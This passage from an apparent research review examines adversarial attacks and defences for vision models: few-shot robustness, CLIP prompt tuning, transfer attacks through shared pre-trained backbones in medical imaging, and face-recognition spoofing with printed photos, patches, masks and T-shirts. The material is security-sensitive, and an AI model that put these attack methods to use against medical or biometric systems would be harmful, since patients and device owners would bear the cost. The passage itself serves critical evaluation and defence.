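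On CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, Subramanya and Pirsiavash's claim looks weaker than they suggest. They report 39.13% robust accuracy for their method and 34.24% for their own run of adversarial querying, but Goldblum and colleagues had already published 44.80% for adversarial querying with R2-D2 on that benchmark. The networks and classifiers differ, so this does not prove the older method better, but the newer one had not beaten the best published version of it. On one large network, DenseNet-161, the re-run of adversarial querying scored only 16.69%, less than always giving the same answer would, which looks more like failed training than a fair measure of the method.

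The two approaches seem close, and robust transfer learning probably did poorly in 2019 in large part because of the details of how it was done. In the newer experiments, a linear classifier on a robustly trained network scored 27.96%. Averaging the parameters during training raised the score to 30.63%, and replacing the linear classifier with the borrowed prototypes raised it to 33.41%.

Both groups agree that a developer should leave the embedding network unchanged when a new class arrives. Goldblum and colleagues found that a MAML model was more accurate when only its last layer was re-trained than when every layer was (25.15% vs. 23.07% under attack, and 40.06% vs. 33.45% on clean images). Subramanya and Pirsiavash found that attacking the new examples while fitting the linear classifier slightly lowered robust accuracy.

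Extra artificial data can make the model less robust at this stage. In one experiment, adding many invented embeddings to the five examples per class lowered robust accuracy from 30.63% to 19.49%. The generated data that helped on CIFAR-10 consisted of images, which a developer can attack during training. An invented embedding has no pixels to attack, so the classifier learns only from clean points.

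The simpler recipe also allows certified robustness, because the developer can replace PGD training with a method that tracks the full range of outputs a perturbed input could produce. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS at ε = 8/255, Subramanya and Pirsiavash certified 23.25% of answers as correct under any allowed change, compared with 20% for a model that always gives the same answer. Clean accuracy was 37.72%.

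### A claim of almost no loss

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) reported far higher figures in *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples*, with 66.33% clean and 65.80% robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet and no adversarial training. They train the network to recognise blurred images, on the theory that attacks mostly alter fine detail, and then average its predictions over several degrees of blur.

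There is good reason to doubt this robustness. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, the method scored 77.08% under AutoAttack but 75.93% under PGD. AutoAttack counts an answer as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks, two of which are improved forms of PGD, so its score should normally be lower. A higher score suggests the attacks are failing to find the model's weak points.

The protection also depends almost entirely on the blur. The model kept 72.26% accuracy under PGD with a fixed heavy blur, but 3.46% when the same training used a light blur that removed only the finest detail. An adaptive attack aimed at the blurring would therefore be the natural test, but the published figures come from standard PGD and AutoAttack.

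Even if the figures hold, the method has a practical limitation: it adjusts the model using the unlabelled query pictures, which assumes that a batch of them arrives together. Without this adjustment, robust accuracy on 5-shot CIFAR-FS fell from 75.93% to 61.82%.

### Adapting CLIP

Recent work mostly starts from vision-language models such as CLIP. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with the embeddings of short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), defences for CLIP fall into three families: adversarial training of the image network, adversarial prompt tuning, and defences that run only when CLIP classifies a picture and don't change the model.

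Adversarial prompt tuning is the family of methods best suited to scarce labels. The developer replaces the words around the class name in the prompt with lists of numbers and adjusts those numbers on attacked examples, while nearly everything else stays fixed. More labels help only if the adjustable part can use them. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024) found in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* that a baseline with fixed text prompts did not improve with more training examples, so their method, FAP, tunes the text and image sides together.

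Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found a new weakness in such tuning. They took an adversarially trained version of CLIP and tuned it on half the classes in each of 11 datasets, with 16 examples per class. They then tested it on both halves, though the model had only the class names for the other half. The attack was 100-step PGD at ε = 4/255, and the table gives averages over the 11 datasets.

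| Method | Seen classes, clean | Seen classes, robust | Unseen classes, clean | Unseen classes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CLIP, no tuning | 44.51% | 14.62% | 42.16% | 16.14% |
| APT, an earlier text-only method | 58.62% | 27.40% | 30.13% | 10.96% |
| FAP | 58.00% | 27.96% | 39.77% | 16.17% |
| ADAPT, their text-only method | 60.04% | 27.48% | 38.98% | 15.65% |
| ADAPT, text and image | 56.82% | 28.52% | 41.39% | 17.76% |

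Training on sixteen examples per class nearly doubled robust accuracy on those classes. Under APT, however, robustness to attacks on the unseen classes kept falling as training went on, and ended well below that of the untuned model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, which are features that happen to resist attack on the training classes but are uninformative about others.

ADAPT trains a second set of "decoy" prompts to absorb those shortcuts and pushes the real prompt away from them. It also penalises the real prompt for straying from the hand-written text. Removing this penalty hurt performance most, lowering robust accuracy on unseen classes from 15.65% to 12.54%.

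ADAPT repairs most of the harm done by tuning but adds very little beyond that. On unseen classes, the text-only version is still slightly less robust than the untuned model. Under AutoAttack, on ten of the datasets, the version that tunes text and images scored 13.79% on unseen classes, against 13.18% without tuning. In a separate test with one labelled example per class, text-only ADAPT beat the untuned model by 1.9 points of robust accuracy.

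*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports much better results for its own method, with 65.96% clean and 58.42% robust accuracy on ImageNet. Its attack was probably weaker than the one Chen and colleagues used, since FAP's robust accuracy is 22.33% on ImageNet in this comparison and only 13.89% on the seen half of ImageNet in theirs. But a weaker attack cannot explain why the new method scores more than twice as high as FAP under the same attack. A jump this large needs confirmation from an independent adaptive attack, given the history of broken defences that NIST describes.

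### How far this is from a face, a program or a scan

None of these benchmarks includes face-recognition data, malware or medical scans. The 11 datasets used with CLIP cover everyday objects, pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, textures, human actions and satellite images.

Robustness may carry over best between similar classes, which could help face recognition, since a new customer's face is much like the faces on which the network trained. On a dataset of bird species, where all the classes are alike, Subramanya and Pirsiavash's simple method reached 44.33% robust accuracy with five examples, compared with 33.41% on Mini-ImageNet. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint. A face recognition system must also reject strangers, which a five-way task doesn't test because every query picture belongs to one of the five classes.

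Little of this carries over to malware, where pixel budgets do not apply and malware authors may deliberately make a new family different from older ones.

Medical scans are images, so the methods would at least run on them. A hospital trying to recognise a rare disease would need thousands of labelled scans of other conditions for the robust training stage, or have to rely on everyday photographs, which look nothing like scans. Results on satellite images, which are also very different from everyday photographs, give some reason for concern. Before tuning, CLIP correctly classified 22.36% of attacked images of the unseen land types. After APT tuned it on other land types, it classified 5.33% correctly, the largest such drop in any of the 11 datasets.

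## Does building on a public pre-trained model help the attacker?

A public pre-trained model can help the attacker a great deal, because an attack prepared on one model built from it may also work on another. How much it helps depends on the task. In the main medical experiment on this question, the effect was very large for photographs of the eye, weaker for chest X-rays, and slight or even reversed for tissue samples.

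### Why a shared origin matters

Few organisations can afford to pre-train a large network, so developers with few labels choose from the same short list of public models. They reuse the backbone, which computes the embeddings, and add a small classifier of their own.

The whole model computes *h*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the backbone and *h* is the classifier. If the developer trains only *h*, an attacker can download *f* and look for a change δ within the budget that minimises

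$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),$$

the similarity between the embeddings of the altered image and the original. Whatever *h* does, it then works from an embedding that no longer describes the picture. The attacker has carried out a white-box attack on most of the model without even knowing which classes it recognises.

Few-shot researchers advise leaving the embedding network unchanged, which preserves its robustness if it was robustly trained. This advice is risky with an ordinary public network, because freezing it leaves in place weaknesses that anyone can study.

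If the developer also fine-tunes *f*, it moves away from the public version, and the attack then depends on how much the two models descended from that version still have in common. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, suggest that pre-training brings models' decision boundaries, the surfaces at which a model's answer changes, closer together. If two boundaries nearly coincide, a change that carries an image across one will often carry it across the other. Pre-trained networks with the same architecture start from identical parameters, and although networks with different architectures can't, they may still retain similar features from ImageNet.

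### Eyes, chests and lymph nodes

Bortsova and colleagues used three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in 88,702 retinal photographs, 14 conditions in 112,120 chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in 327,680 small images cut from slides of lymph-node tissue. They trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, starting from either parameters pre-trained on ImageNet or random ones. Their attacker could alter the images but could not query the target or read its parameters. Each result below is the average for two attacks, 20-step PGD and the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

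The perturbation budget was ε = 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 1% of the brightness range. It was the largest of six budgets that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image, although the researchers judged this partly by eye and ran no blinded test with doctors. Shuffling the same pixel changes into random positions barely affected performance, so the damage did not come from noise as such.

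They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect model scores 1, and a score below 0.5 means the model ranks the negative case higher more often than not. The table shows the results when the target and surrogate models had the same architecture and training images.

| Target | Surrogate | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
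|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained | Random start | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random start | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start | Random start | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random start | Pre-trained | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

For eye images, the pre-trained target's AUC collapsed when the surrogate was also pre-trained, but was 0.80 when the surrogate had started from random parameters. Pre-training had made the target vulnerable specifically to attacks built on other pre-trained models. Shared initial parameters cannot be the whole explanation, because when the two networks had different architectures, the AUC was still 0.24 if both were pre-trained, compared with 0.55 if both were randomly initialised.

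On lymph-node images, however, attacks transferred better between randomly initialised models than between pre-trained ones. Bortsova and colleagues link this to how much pre-training helped with each task. Pre-training raised the clean AUC by 0.08 on eye images, 0.03 on chest images and not at all on lymph-node images, and its effect on transferability followed the same order. That makes sense if a network keeps more of its ImageNet features when they help with the new task, but three tasks are too few to establish a rule.

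To reverse the ranking completely and produce an AUC of 0.00, the attacker has to lower the scores of the diseased eyes and raise those of the healthy ones, which means altering the whole test set and knowing the right answer for each image. The figure measures how well the attack transfers. A fraudster who altered only a few scans would change the AUC much less.

### When the target has few images

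Bortsova and colleagues then cut the target's training data to about a tenth and gave the attacker a surrogate trained on ten times as many images as the target, with no overlap between the two sets. This resembles a small hospital facing a well-equipped attacker. Each target and its surrogate started from the same type of parameters, either pre-trained on ImageNet or random.

| | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
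|---|---|---|---|
| Target's images (training and validation) | 3,906 | 3,989 | 14,892 |
| **Pre-trained target**, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Attack from the same architecture | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Attack from a different architecture | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| **Randomly initialised target**, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Attack from the same architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Attack from a different architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

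The attack had almost no effect on the randomly initialised eye model, but that model was barely useful even without an attack, with an AUC of 0.61. It had learned little about eye disease, so an attacker had little to disrupt. No clinic would accept such poor routine performance to avoid an AUC of 0.13 during an attack.

Lymph nodes are the exception, because there the randomly initialised model performed slightly better than the pre-trained one and kept an AUC of 0.78 under attack. The developer could therefore have avoided the public model without losing performance. But this target had nearly four times as many images as the other two, and pre-training had not helped on this task even with ten times as much data. The trade-off between performance and robustness is hardest to avoid for tasks like the eye images, where labels are few and ImageNet features help.

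These results support the premise that relying on shared models helps attackers, at least for some tasks. The randomly initialised models trained on small datasets were the hardest targets in the study, so the results don't support the claim that a small training set makes a model easier to attack.

### What private data protect

Earlier medical experiments, including those of Finlayson and colleagues, used the same images to train the target and surrogate models. An outside attacker could not do this if the hospital kept its scans private. Bortsova and colleagues therefore split each dataset into halves with no patients in common, and trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the other.

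For randomly initialised models with the same architecture, private data raised the AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56 for eyes, from 0.48 to 0.56 for chests and from 0.41 to 0.67 for lymph nodes. Halving the surrogate's data again raised the AUC for eyes to 0.75. The two halves came from the same source, so scans from another hospital's machines might have given more protection. When the architectures also differed, private data made a substantial further difference only for eyes.

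A small developer who uses a pre-trained model can rely much less on keeping its training data private. The eye model trained on 3,906 private images still fell to 0.13, although the surrogate had seen none of them. The chest X-ray model fell only from 0.69 to 0.58. Private data may have protected it better, but its training set was also smaller than in the first experiment, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

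Research on ordinary photographs has the same problem. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) finds that most existing transfer methods were tested with surrogates and targets whose training data overlap, which exaggerates the threat from a true outsider.

### One pattern for seven pathology models

Since 2020, developers in pathology have been able to build on foundation models, which suit their work better than ImageNet networks. A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on tissue slides, sometimes millions of them, mostly without labels. A hospital can put a small classifier on top of it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven public models of this kind in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*.

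The attack used one model, UNI2-h, to compute a single noise pattern that pushes embeddings away from their original values, then added it to every test image. The task was to distinguish nine kinds of tissue. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell to 12.27%, about what guessing would give. On models not used to compute the pattern, accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% for Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% for Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

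The seven targets were not fine-tuned from UNI2-h, so this result goes beyond the inheritance that Bortsova and colleagues studied. All seven are vision transformers trained on pathology images, and Wang and colleagues infer that they represent tissue in similar ways. If so, switching to another public model would be a poor defence.

However, the budget was 20/255 of the brightness range, about eight times what Bortsova and colleagues allowed. The same pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20% on a collection of other tumour types. Wang and colleagues warn that proprietary and perhaps regulated products are at risk, but they did not test any.

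Keeping the hospital's images private does little against an attack of this kind, because the attacker does not need them to attack a public backbone. Wang and colleagues needed only 900 images to make the pattern, and using 100,000 brought no significant improvement. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports a similar result for CLIP. The average success rate in classification was 69.2% with one image collection and 65.4% with another, and the choice of surrogate networks mattered far more. Private data can still make the target's own parameters harder to imitate.

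Other medical evidence is weaker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) found that attacks transferred well between models that outline organs in three-dimensional scans, but generally did not transfer on one dataset, Hecktor. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report that attacks transferred in 72–82% of cases between older convolutional networks and 91–93% between transformers. Those figures deserve little weight, because the researchers never fine-tuned the networks for the medical tasks and counted every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, even if the network would also have been wrong about the original scan.

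### How the developer fine-tunes

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of the public model. LoRA, a popular alternative, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a few small matrices that modify their effect. It appeals to developers with little data or computing power, but the resulting model stays much closer to the public original.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) prepared attacks on three public backbones and tested them on fine-tuned versions of each. Versions fine-tuned with LoRA classified 5–16% of the attacked images correctly, while fully fine-tuned versions classified 76–92% correctly. Attacks rarely transferred between unrelated backbones, and the transfers followed no clear pattern, unlike in the pathology experiment.

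Full fine-tuning may not give a hospital the same protection. These models had all of ImageNet to learn from, over a million labelled photographs, which gave them plenty of room to move away from the original. Bortsova and colleagues' attacker also had a better surrogate, trained on other people's eye images, instead of the untouched public model. Either difference could explain why their pre-trained eye model stayed so vulnerable, and neither experiment varied both.

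Full fine-tuning has no such advantage against a white-box attacker. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) followed 231 models built from one pre-trained vision transformer. On a set of 256 everyday object classes, robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 1/255 rose to about 25% early in fine-tuning and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90%. On a combined measure of accuracy and robustness, LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on four of five datasets. Robustness to a change of style, such as from photographs to sketches, levelled off instead of falling, and full fine-tuning gave the best results.

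Resistance to poor images is not good evidence of resistance to attack. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested resistance to poor images in medicine. They fine-tuned two models that outline structures in medical images, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, and degraded the test images with blur, noise and faults typical of each kind of scanner. They measured IoU, the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. IoU fell by an average of 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning.

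Most of that gap comes from SAM-Med2D. Under general faults such as blur and noise, it lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning, while MedSAM lost 0.025 and 0.021. On three of its five tasks, MedSAM lost less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The experiment included no deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show whether attacks transfer.

### Is it worth hiding the design?

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of clinical systems to withhold the architecture, the starting parameters and the names of any public training data, and to consider avoiding standard components. They recommend this only in addition to explicit defences, and only where it does not seriously reduce performance. They advise against hiding how a system was evaluated, including the description of the test datasets, because that would make it harder to ensure the system is safe.

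Secrecy is usually considered weak protection, since designs leak and a careful defender assumes that the attacker knows them. Even if the fine-tuning details stay secret, hiding them achieves little once the attacker has the backbone. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 models from 21 public backbones and compared attackers who knew different things about how the target had been fine-tuned. In one test, an attacker who had only the backbone did at least as well on average as one whose surrogate came from the same backbone and matched every detail of the target's fine-tuning except the batch size.

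Arakelyan and colleagues also claim that attacking through the backbone beats a strong black-box attack, but they limited the black-box attack to 10 queries per image. NIST reports that recent methods use fewer than 1,000 queries, which suggests that a real attacker would use many more than 10.

The remaining secret worth keeping is which backbone the developer used, but it is hard to keep. There are few candidates, and Wang and colleagues found that a pattern made with several public models transfers more evenly to public models that were not used to make it. Some developers publish their model, as Google did with the file classifier used in Gmail. An attacker who can query the target may not need a surrogate. Secrecy could still make it harder to attack a hospital system that outsiders cannot query, but if the design leaks, the hospital may need years to replace it.

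Avoiding standard components is the better part of the advice when a model can work well without them, because it changes the model itself and not just what people know about it. A developer can easily check this by training one model from ImageNet parameters and another from random ones. If the randomly initialised model works as well, as it did for lymph nodes, using the public model is an unnecessary risk. For the eye images, starting from the public model was the only way to get a useful model from 3,906 examples.

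Publishing robust backbones might help developers in that position. Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier work which found that adversarial pre-training on ImageNet improved robustness to white-box attacks, but they leave open whether it would help against transferred ones. Models built on a robust backbone should be harder to fool, but they might also resemble one another more closely, so an attack that fooled one would be more likely to fool them all.

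## How can face recognition be fooled, and what protects it?

The simplest way to fool face recognition is to use a printed photograph, which requires no machine learning. A photograph of the owner unlocked most of the phones that the consumer group Which? has tested since October 2022. Patterns computed to mislead a recogniser also work in front of real cameras, but so far only in small trials, and more often to hide a person's identity than to impersonate someone else. Developers can block printed photographs by checking that the camera sees a live face, but these checks do much worse on fakes that were missing from their training data.

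### One photograph and a threshold

Phones and border gates use face verification, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. As Kilany and Mahfouz explain in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026), software finds the face in the new picture, turns and scales it to a standard position, and passes it to a network, whose embedding the system compares with the enrolled one. A common measure is cosine similarity,

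$$s = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(x_{\text{ref}})}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x_{\text{ref}})\|},$$

where *x* is the new picture, *x*ᵣₑᶠ is the enrolled one and *f* is the network. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If it reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. Face identification, the other common use, compares one face with everyone in a database and returns the closest.

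Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and Anna has enrolled one photograph. These scores are invented:

| Person at the camera | Score without an attack | Score with an attack | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.72 | 0.31 | The system no longer recognises her (dodging) |
| Boris | 0.05 | 0.46 | The system accepts him as Anna (impersonation) |

Dodging is usually easier than impersonation, because Anna can move her embedding in any direction away from the stored one, while Boris has to move his towards one particular point. Dodging helps a person avoid detection by a watch list, but on her own phone it would only lock her out.

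Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, but raises the false non-match rate, which is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A threshold of 0.50 would stop Boris, but it would also turn Anna away more often in bad light. A false match rate of 0.1% applies to strangers who make no effort to look like Anna, so it is a poor guide to how often the system would accept someone who does.

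### Where the attacker interferes

Most research on adversarial examples is about digital attacks, in which the attacker changes the pixels after the camera has taken the picture. This works only if the attacker can upload a file or intercept the picture between the camera and the recogniser. An attacker with that access could instead replace the real picture with fake video of someone else, which is called an injection attack.

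An attacker without that access has to put something in front of the camera. This can be an object with a pattern computed against a surrogate model, such as a pair of printed glasses, or it can be a photograph, a video on a screen or a mask, none of which requires any knowledge of neural networks. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 30107, these are all presentation attacks, because the definition covers anything presented to the sensor in order to interfere with the system. The difference still matters to a defender, because a computed pattern exploits a weakness in the network, while a photograph works by looking like the victim.

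Changing light, head movements and the limits of printing can all weaken a physical artefact, but they don't affect digital changes to an image. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that researchers have struggled to transfer make-up attacks to the real world. A high success rate on digital files is therefore weak evidence that an attack would fool a camera at a door.

### Patterns worn on the face

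Wearable attacks on face recognition go back to printed eyeglass frames, which Sharif and colleagues introduced in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), according to Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. In a later, small test of printed glasses, a recogniser misidentified the wearer as the intended victim in an average of 67.58% of video frames, as Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) report in *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*. Researchers have since tried stickers, make-up, fabric masks and projected light, all of which appear in the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026).

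Kaznacheev and colleagues tested whether a worn patch designed against one face recogniser would also fool another. They developed one pattern using only similarity scores from ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, and tested it on FaceNet. Ten people wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera and moving their heads. The researchers added ten reference photographs of each person to a large public face collection and counted the video frames in which the system matched the wearer to somebody else.

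ArcFace failed on 63–72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the collection, and FaceNet failed on 92–99%. Strangely, the attack worked better on FaceNet, which it was not designed for. Digital tests suggest why, and the table gives the share of faces that each recogniser failed to match in them.

| What covered part of the face | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| A plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
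| The same part of another person's face | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| The computed pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% |

On ArcFace, nearly all of the effect came from the computation. On FaceNet, a piece of a stranger's face had most of the same effect, so much of the apparent transfer may be due to FaceNet's difficulty with partly covered faces. The published results include no such comparison for the physical trial.

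The paper calls that trial a proof of concept under controlled indoor conditions, although it also reports results in outdoor daylight. The trial included only ten people, and thousands of video frames don't make up for that because frames of the same person are nearly identical. It tested only dodging attacks, and neither recogniser was a commercial product.

Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, attacked recognisers that use near-infrared light, which some systems rely on in the dark. They put marks on volunteers' faces that were invisible to people but visible to an infrared camera. Averaged over four recognisers, the attack succeeded on 82.46% of video frames, compared with 64.18% for an earlier attack with printed glasses and 45.84% for similar marks placed at random, without optimisation. One recogniser,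 ResNeSt, failed on 90.91% of frames with random marks, so its failures are little evidence of the attack's quality. The paper does not give the number of volunteers.

In digital tests without access to a model's parameters, the attack succeeded more often at dodging (65.45% on average) than at impersonation (51.77%).

### Commercial cameras and online services

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera without access to its software. Five volunteers held up a phone showing a pattern made for them with three surrogate recognisers. In 125 trials of each method, the two versions of the new attack prevented correct recognition 56% and 48% of the time, compared with 24–28% for three older attacks. The camera still recognised people who held up a plain screen or a random pattern, so this test is better evidence than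 the physical trial on FaceNet that the computed pattern itself has an effect.

The volunteers were authorised users, so a successful attack shut them out instead of letting an intruder in. On Face++, an online recognition service, average similarity scores were 0.755 and 0.777 with the same patterns, and 0.784 to 0.804 with the older attacks. Leonenkova and colleagues give neither the scores without a pattern nor the threshold, so we can't tell whether Face++ would have rejected anybody. *Flux-Guard* (2026), which covers digital impersonation, reports high average similarity to the intended victim on Face++ and on Aliyun, another commercial service, but an average doesn't show how many of the pictures the services would have accepted.

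*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) reports an impersonation attack that uses master faces, a set of faces chosen to resemble as many people as possible between them. Companies often disclose which commercial recognition service they use, so the attacker can pay for the same service and use it to prepare the set. With 5 to 30 login attempts, the attack succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as strangers' ordinary faces did at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.50 times as often at 1 in 100,000.

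Even with these multiples, the risk to a single account would be fairly low. If an ordinary stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted on each attempt, 30 attempts give about a 0.3% chance, and the largest multiple raises that to about 2.5%. With five attempts at the stricter setting, the chance stays below 0.05%. But an attacker who could try thousands of accounts would expect to get into some of them. A strict threshold and a low limit on attempts both help against this attack.

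### An illusion that works mostly on paper

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used a stage illusion to lay a faint image of one person's face over another's before the light reached the camera. They claim high success in impersonation against five recognisers. Their headline figure is that ArcFace accepted 32.75% of the attacked frames, but this used a threshold loose enough to accept 5% of strangers. The figures at a false match rate of 1% are more informative:

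| Recogniser | Frames accepted as the intended victim | Frames accepted as some third person | Genuine comparisons wrongly rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.00% | 13.46% | 0.00% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 3.70% |
| MagFace | 0.00% | 0.04% | 14.81% |

ArcFace never accepted the attacker as the intended victim. It matched the mixed face to unrelated people instead, which could matter in a database search but would not unlock a particular person's phone. The attack worked better on buffalo_l and AdaFace, where the victim's match rate was five to seven times the rate for unrelated people. MagFace resisted almost completely, but it also rejected 14.81% of genuine comparisons, so part of its resistance may come from a general tendency to reject matches.

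The researchers photographed pictures of 100 people on a laptop screen rather than live participants, which made the experiment easy to repeat but left out movement, skin and the depth of a real head.

### The printed photograph

Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133, or 64%, with a flat printed photo. The share unlocked was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Photos did not unlock Apple's phones, which measure depth, or Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10, which use an ordinary camera. They also did not unlock Samsung's Galaxy S26 series, although a photo had unlocked the S25 range.

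The Dutch Consumers' Association got similar results. According to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026), a photo of the owner unlocked 92 of the 133 phones that the association had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale. That is 69%, up from 43% three years earlier. Even a €1,300 Oppo phone failed. Neither organisation sampled phones at random or weighted them by sales, so the figures don't show what share of phones in use a photo can unlock. But both tested finished products under the conditions a thief would face, so their results are more relevant to everyday risk than most research on computed patterns.

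The phone makers mostly treat face unlock as a convenience. Honor and Fairphone told Which? that their flat-image systems are not meant for sensitive transactions, and Fairphone added that Android keeps such systems out of financial apps. This limits the damage, but a thief who fools the system can still read messages and email.

Designers train face recognisers to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same person in different light, on different cameras and at different ages, so a recogniser also accepts a photograph in place of the real face. More accurate recognisers can therefore be easier to fool this way. Ibsen and colleagues compiled earlier tests in which, at a false match rate of 0.1%, FaceNet accepted 99.8% of printed and replayed faces and VGG-Face accepted 92.7%. An older algorithm accepted only 36.1%, but it also rejected many genuine users.

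Masks have given more mixed results. In tests up to the mid-2010s, most recognisers accepted more than 78% of three-dimensional masks. In a later test with custom silicone masks for eight people, two commercial systems accepted at most 28.20% at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, and none at the stricter setting of 0.01%.

### Faces on T-shirts

Ibsen and colleagues tested T-shirts because border agencies had already identified them as a possible problem. They printed 100 computer-generated faces on shirts and made 1,608 attack recordings of eight people wearing them. Each synthetic face could stand in for an enrolled user.

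For the attack to work, a face detector must find the face printed on the T-shirt, and the recogniser must then match it. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* that three common detectors found the printed face in more than 99% of cases. They usually found the wearer's real face too, unless the wearer hid it. When the system processed only the printed face, two recognisers accepted about 99% of the attacks. That figure assumes the attacker has the same picture the system uses for comparison, for example from an identity document.

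The shirts work for the same reason an ordinary photograph does, without any adversarial pattern. They show that the steps before the embedding also matter, because the system has to determine which face in the picture belongs to the person standing there.

### Would more photographs of each person help?

Enrolling more photographs would make recognition steadier, but it would not stop a printed photo. Suppose that two pictures of Anna have an average similarity of ρ and that whatever differs between them is unrelated from picture to picture. If the system stores the average of *K* embeddings, like the prototypes used in few-shot learning, a new picture of Anna scores about

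$$s_K = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}}.$$

With ρ = 0.6, Anna's score rises from 0.60 with one enrolled photograph to 0.75 with ten. Her score can then drop further before it falls below a fixed threshold, which should make dodging harder. The score of a perfect print of one of the enrolled photographs falls from 1.00 to 0.80, still above Anna's own. A print of any other photograph of her scores about 0.75, the same as hers. No threshold can therefore let Anna in and keep her photograph out, however many pictures she enrols.

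Enrolling several photographs of a person instead of one could help against an attack that exploits accidental features of a single picture, such as an unusual shadow, because averaging dilutes those features. But the extra photographs could also make the system easier to fool if it stores them separately and accepts a match with any of them, because each one gives an impostor another chance.

Experiments have not yet established how large these effects are. Kaznacheev and colleagues used ten reference photos per person, and their patch still fooled both recognisers on most frames. The attack therefore does not require that only one photo be enrolled, but they did not repeat the trial with one photo or fifty. The other attack studies covered here did not vary the number either. A simple test would reuse the same attack recordings with a different number of reference photos each time.

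Scarce training data cannot be the main cause of the weakness, because VGG-Face learned from 2.6 million images and buffalo_l from 5.2 million, and both accepted some of the mixed faces in the Ghost Attack. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*. They electronically disturbed a phone camera while it filmed pictures of 50 people on a screen, and measured how often recognisers failed to match frames of the same person at a false match rate of 0.1%.

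| Recogniser | Training images | Failed matches, clean | Failed matches, with interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| antelopev2 | 17 million faces | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| buffalo_l | 5.2 million faces | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GhostFaceNet | Same collection as buffalo_l | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| VeriLook, a commercial product | Not public | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| DINOv3 | About 1.6 billion general images | 0.66% | 100.0% |

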